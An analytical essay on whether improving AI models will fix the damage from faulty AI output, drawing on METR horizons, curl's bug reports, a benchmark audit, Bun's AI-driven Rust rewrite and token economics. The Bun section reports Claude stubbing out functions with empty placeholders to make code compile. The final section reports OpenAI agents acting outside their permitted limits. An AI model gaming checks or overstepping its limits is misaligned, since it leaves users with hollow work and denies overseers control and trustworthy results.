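Some of the damage from bad AI output can't be undone, but the output may only be a temporary problem. AI models improve quickly, and some people expect later ones to remove the problem. Their argument has four premises.

1. Better models make fewer errors per task.
2. Models can take over the checking.
3. Later models can repair the faults that earlier ones left behind.
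4. Competition rewards models that write good code.

The argument doesn't need all four. Nobody would have to check models' work if they hardly ever made mistakes, and people could tolerate many mistakes if the models found and repaired them with little effort.

### Fewer errors, longer tasks and more output

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

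Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for work that nobody checks, and the horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is also growing fast. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it doubled about every four months.

A simple formula reproduces the fourfold gap. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

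H / (H + t).

The table applies it to two models.

| Chance of success | Longest task with a one-hour horizon | Longest task with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |

The last row is the least certain, because measuring a 1% failure rate takes a great many faultless test tasks. But the pattern explains why a model can do two days' work and still need supervision. A programmer who can check an hour's work in 15 minutes gains from a model that succeeds half the time. Someone who wants to skip the check has to give the model much shorter tasks.

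People also give better models harder work. By the formula, a model with a one-hour horizon fails at one in five 15-minute tasks. A successor with a 16-hour horizon also fails at one in five if people give it four-hour tasks. Each of those failures wastes more computing and probably takes longer to find.

The number of faults can rise even as models improve, because the amount of output also grows. If output triples while the fault rate halves, the number of faults rises by half. Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, reports that lines of code per developer grew 3.5-fold between June 2025 and June 2026. Faults per line would have had to fall by 71% to keep the number of faults per developer the same.

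A team can still benefit from better models even if the number of faults rises. If it went from 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, to 3,000 changes, 150 of them faulty, it would have 2,850 good changes instead of 900. Whether the team can use them depends on who looks for the faults. If the same few reviewers do, each has three times as much to read. At DataFusion, the queue of unreviewed work was still growing in December 2026.

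### From false reports to too many good ones

The second premise is that AI can do the reading too. The open-source project curl used to pay people who found security flaws in its software, and the payments attracted many false reports written with AI. In May 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that he would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. He wrote in the same post, which Willison reproduces, that the project hadn't yet seen a valid report made with AI's help.

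Stenberg tried several defences, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming people in public helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

By April, according to Help Net Security, Stenberg said that slop reports had stopped and that curl was getting more and more really good ones. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes that nearly every report showed signs of AI use, but between 15% and 16% described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. More of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. In a poll he calls unscientific, people from over 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, though those who had noticed it had the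 most reason to answer.

Better models probably explain much of the change, but curl had also stopped paying for reports, and people who submit a chatbot's guesses in the hope of easy money have little reason to do so for free. The experience of the other projects suggests that the reward wasn't the whole explanation, although Stenberg doesn't say which of them paid for reports. The improvement also concerns only security reports, and maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey still complained of low-quality pull requests.

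Stenberg didn't get his time back when the slop went away. In early April, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the slop tsunami had become "a plain security report tsunami" that took up hours of his day. By late May, according to another post that Willison quotes, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. The reports were long and detailed, and Stenberg was working more than he ever had.

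The proportion of false alarms among curl's vulnerability reports returned to normal, but curl still had more of them to examine because it was receiving more reports. If 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in both 2024 and 2026, then for every 85 false alarms curl examined in 2024, it would have had about 380 by May 2026. In one week in April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April.

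*curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), by the software company Pinggy, says that curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for five weeks from 1 July so that its security team could rest. It blames slop for the closure and says that fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's figures from April and May, which suggest that curl was receiving more good reports than it could handle.

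The flood of bug reports found with AI tools may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, commented on Stenberg's post that the project was clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old. The developer expected fewer reports once the backlog was gone. Projects can also run the same AI tools on new code before releasing it.

Stenberg is less sure, since the tools keep improving and developers keep adding new flaws. Meanwhile, attackers can use the same tools to find flaws before maintainers fix them. AI has made flaws easier to find, so people who can fix them are more valuable.

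### When the writer and the checker miss the same fault

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI used AI to look for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. The best models' scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests for each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249.

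OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the tests were so incomplete that a partial solution could pass.

This is a success for AI checking, since OpenAI says such audits used to be too expensive or impractical on this scale. But the agents and the researcher were less likely than the engineers to notice overly lenient tests, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' review in 4.1%. A checker with this weakness would tend to let bad code through. The engineers also saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so if one in ten of the other 445 was broken, the audit missed about 44 more.

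A checker is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that is still true, having another company's model review the code helps less than one might expect.

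The figure doesn't show how many bugs an AI reviewer would miss, because answering a question is different from looking for faults in someone else's answer. A model may well notice a mistake when told to look for one, but the instruction doesn't help if neither the reviewer nor the model that made the mistake knows the fact that would expose it.

### Repairing old code

Later models may be able to repair even the faults that every checker misses. One example is Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript software. Bun kept crashing or using too much memory because of mistakes that its programming language, Zig, doesn't prevent. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Anthropic's Claude translate the whole program into Rust.

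*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating a program of 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 11 days with one engineer in charge. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two other copies reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, so without AI the project would never have happened.

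Sumner spent much of the time watching for problems. When he asked for code that would compile (translate into a runnable form without errors), Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. By July, people had found 19 things that the new version had broken, and the team had fixed them all. That is one for every 28,000 lines of the old program, though it counts only known faults. Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. In one test, after repeating the same job 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

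Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so outside evidence is valuable. He says Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison found the new version's number in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a software company, also put the translated program into production after the old version failed to recover its database connections when a paused machine restarted.

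Bun published the first stable Rust version in August. An update in September fixed another 202 issues, according to Bun's release notes. That number includes old problems as well as any new ones, so it doesn't show how many faults the translation introduced. But nothing so far suggests that the Rust version is worse than the old one.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old program should catch them in a million lines of new code that no person had fully reviewed. The objection is fair, though Kelley has a stake in the matter because he created Zig, which lost a prominent user in the rewrite. He also argues that some of the improvements, such as a smaller program, came from separate work that the team could have done in Zig. He admits he hadn't expected AI to manage the translation at all.

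One of the 19 faults supports his point about the tests. Zig always runs a certain kind of safety check, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the finished program. One of these checks contained a step that the program needed, so the finished program sometimes failed to update a web page after the page's code changed, even though the developers' version worked. Both the tests and the reviewers missed the fault. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and a writer and a reviewer based on the same model might both overlook that kind of mistake.

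A translation is also much easier to check than most repairs. Claude had a working program to imitate and tests that could run on both versions. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says that a project like this needs excellent tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Code that nobody read when AI wrote it may lack both. A later model can preserve what such code does, but the code alone doesn't show whether that behavior was intended.

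The translation also kept Bun's basic design. It removed a class of memory faults, but it didn't show that AI can restructure a badly designed program. Bun wasn't typical AI slop either, because Sumner had written the first version by hand.

Even so, technical debt could become much less serious if repairing code took little time. In the example of the team slowed down by its own AI-written code, each feature took five hours longer than the last, rising from 70 hours for the first to 105 for the eighth. If a programmer using a better model could clean up the old code in 40 hours after the seventh feature, the eighth would take 70 hours again and the ninth 75. The team would save 35 hours on each, so by the end of the ninth feature the clean-up would have saved more time than it took.

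A team that expects better models to be able to fix today's low-quality output might sensibly leave some of it for them. But the repairs would come too late for customers who had already lost data, or for a laboratory that had already trained a model based on a false result.

### Whether markets reward good code

Choi argues that competition will make models write good code, meaning code that is simple and easy to change. An AI agent has to read existing code before changing it, and AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Simple code takes fewer tokens to read and modify, so developers will prefer models that write it, and AI companies will have to supply such models to keep customers.

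Suppose a tidy version of a feature costs $10 more to produce than a messy one, but saves $1 each time an agent works on it later. A company that expects to change the feature 50 times would save $40 by paying for the tidy version. If it expects to throw the feature away after five changes, the messy version is cheaper.

The market gives people an incentive to choose a model that writes good code only if they also pay for the later changes. A stranger who submits the feature to an open-source project saves $10 by sending the messy version, and the maintainers pay the additional $50. An employee whose bonus depends on merged pull requests also lacks this incentive.

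Buyers also have to recognise good code. Most of the organisations Giray and colleagues surveyed had no objective measure of quality or productivity, so they might easily choose the model that seems fastest. Choi concedes that AI companies currently earn money on every token, so a wordy model brings in more revenue as long as its users stay. Falling token prices weaken the incentive further. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the messy feature would waste ten cents per change instead of a dollar, and few customers would switch models over that.

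Choi's figures don't yet show that markets are rewarding simplicity. The median pull request grew from 68 changed lines to 122 in the year to June 2026, although AI companies were already competing hard. Choi sees this as a messy early phase, and larger pull requests aren't necessarily worse. Choi also suggests that AI may have contributed to a rise in software outages since 2022, but that rise began well before coding agents were common, so it provides little evidence of the agents' effect.

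Choi works for Greptile, which sells AI code review, so it benefits when customers worry about bad code and believe that AI can deal with it. But Choi's economic reasoning is sound for a company that writes its own code, maintains it for years and pays for the tokens. An AI laboratory is such a company, and it can also train its models to avoid the faults that annoy its engineers. The reasoning is much less reassuring for volunteers.

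### Whether reliability follows capability

A lack of skill is only one reason AI can be unreliable. An agent may be able to do a task and still do something it had no permission to do. More skill doesn't automatically prevent this, and it can make the consequences worse because a skilled agent gets further before anyone stops it.

OpenAI lost time to this problem in 2026. In August, it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents acted outside their limits. In September, after another such incident, it announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal safety tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits.

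OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped for long, since by mid-November it had published the system card for a later model, Astra 6.2. The later release doesn't show whether the company had made its models more reliable or had only added better safeguards. Safeguards can be enough for a release, but people have to build and maintain them, and they may also prevent some useful work.

Pauses on this scale slow research but do not cancel the gain from AI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's research, and the laboratory makes no progress during pauses. If pauses take up two weeks of a year, the laboratory loses as much progress as it would make in four weeks without AI. It still makes as much progress that year as it would in 100 weeks without AI. Pauses would have to take up half the year to cancel the doubling.

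Pauses could still matter to forecasts in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because they would weaken that effect if they grew longer or more frequent with each model. Whether they become more common depends partly on how much work the agents do. If an agent oversteps its limits once in 100,000 tasks, a laboratory that runs a million tasks a month has 10 incidents in that time. If the next model is five times as reliable but runs ten times as many tasks, the laboratory has 20.
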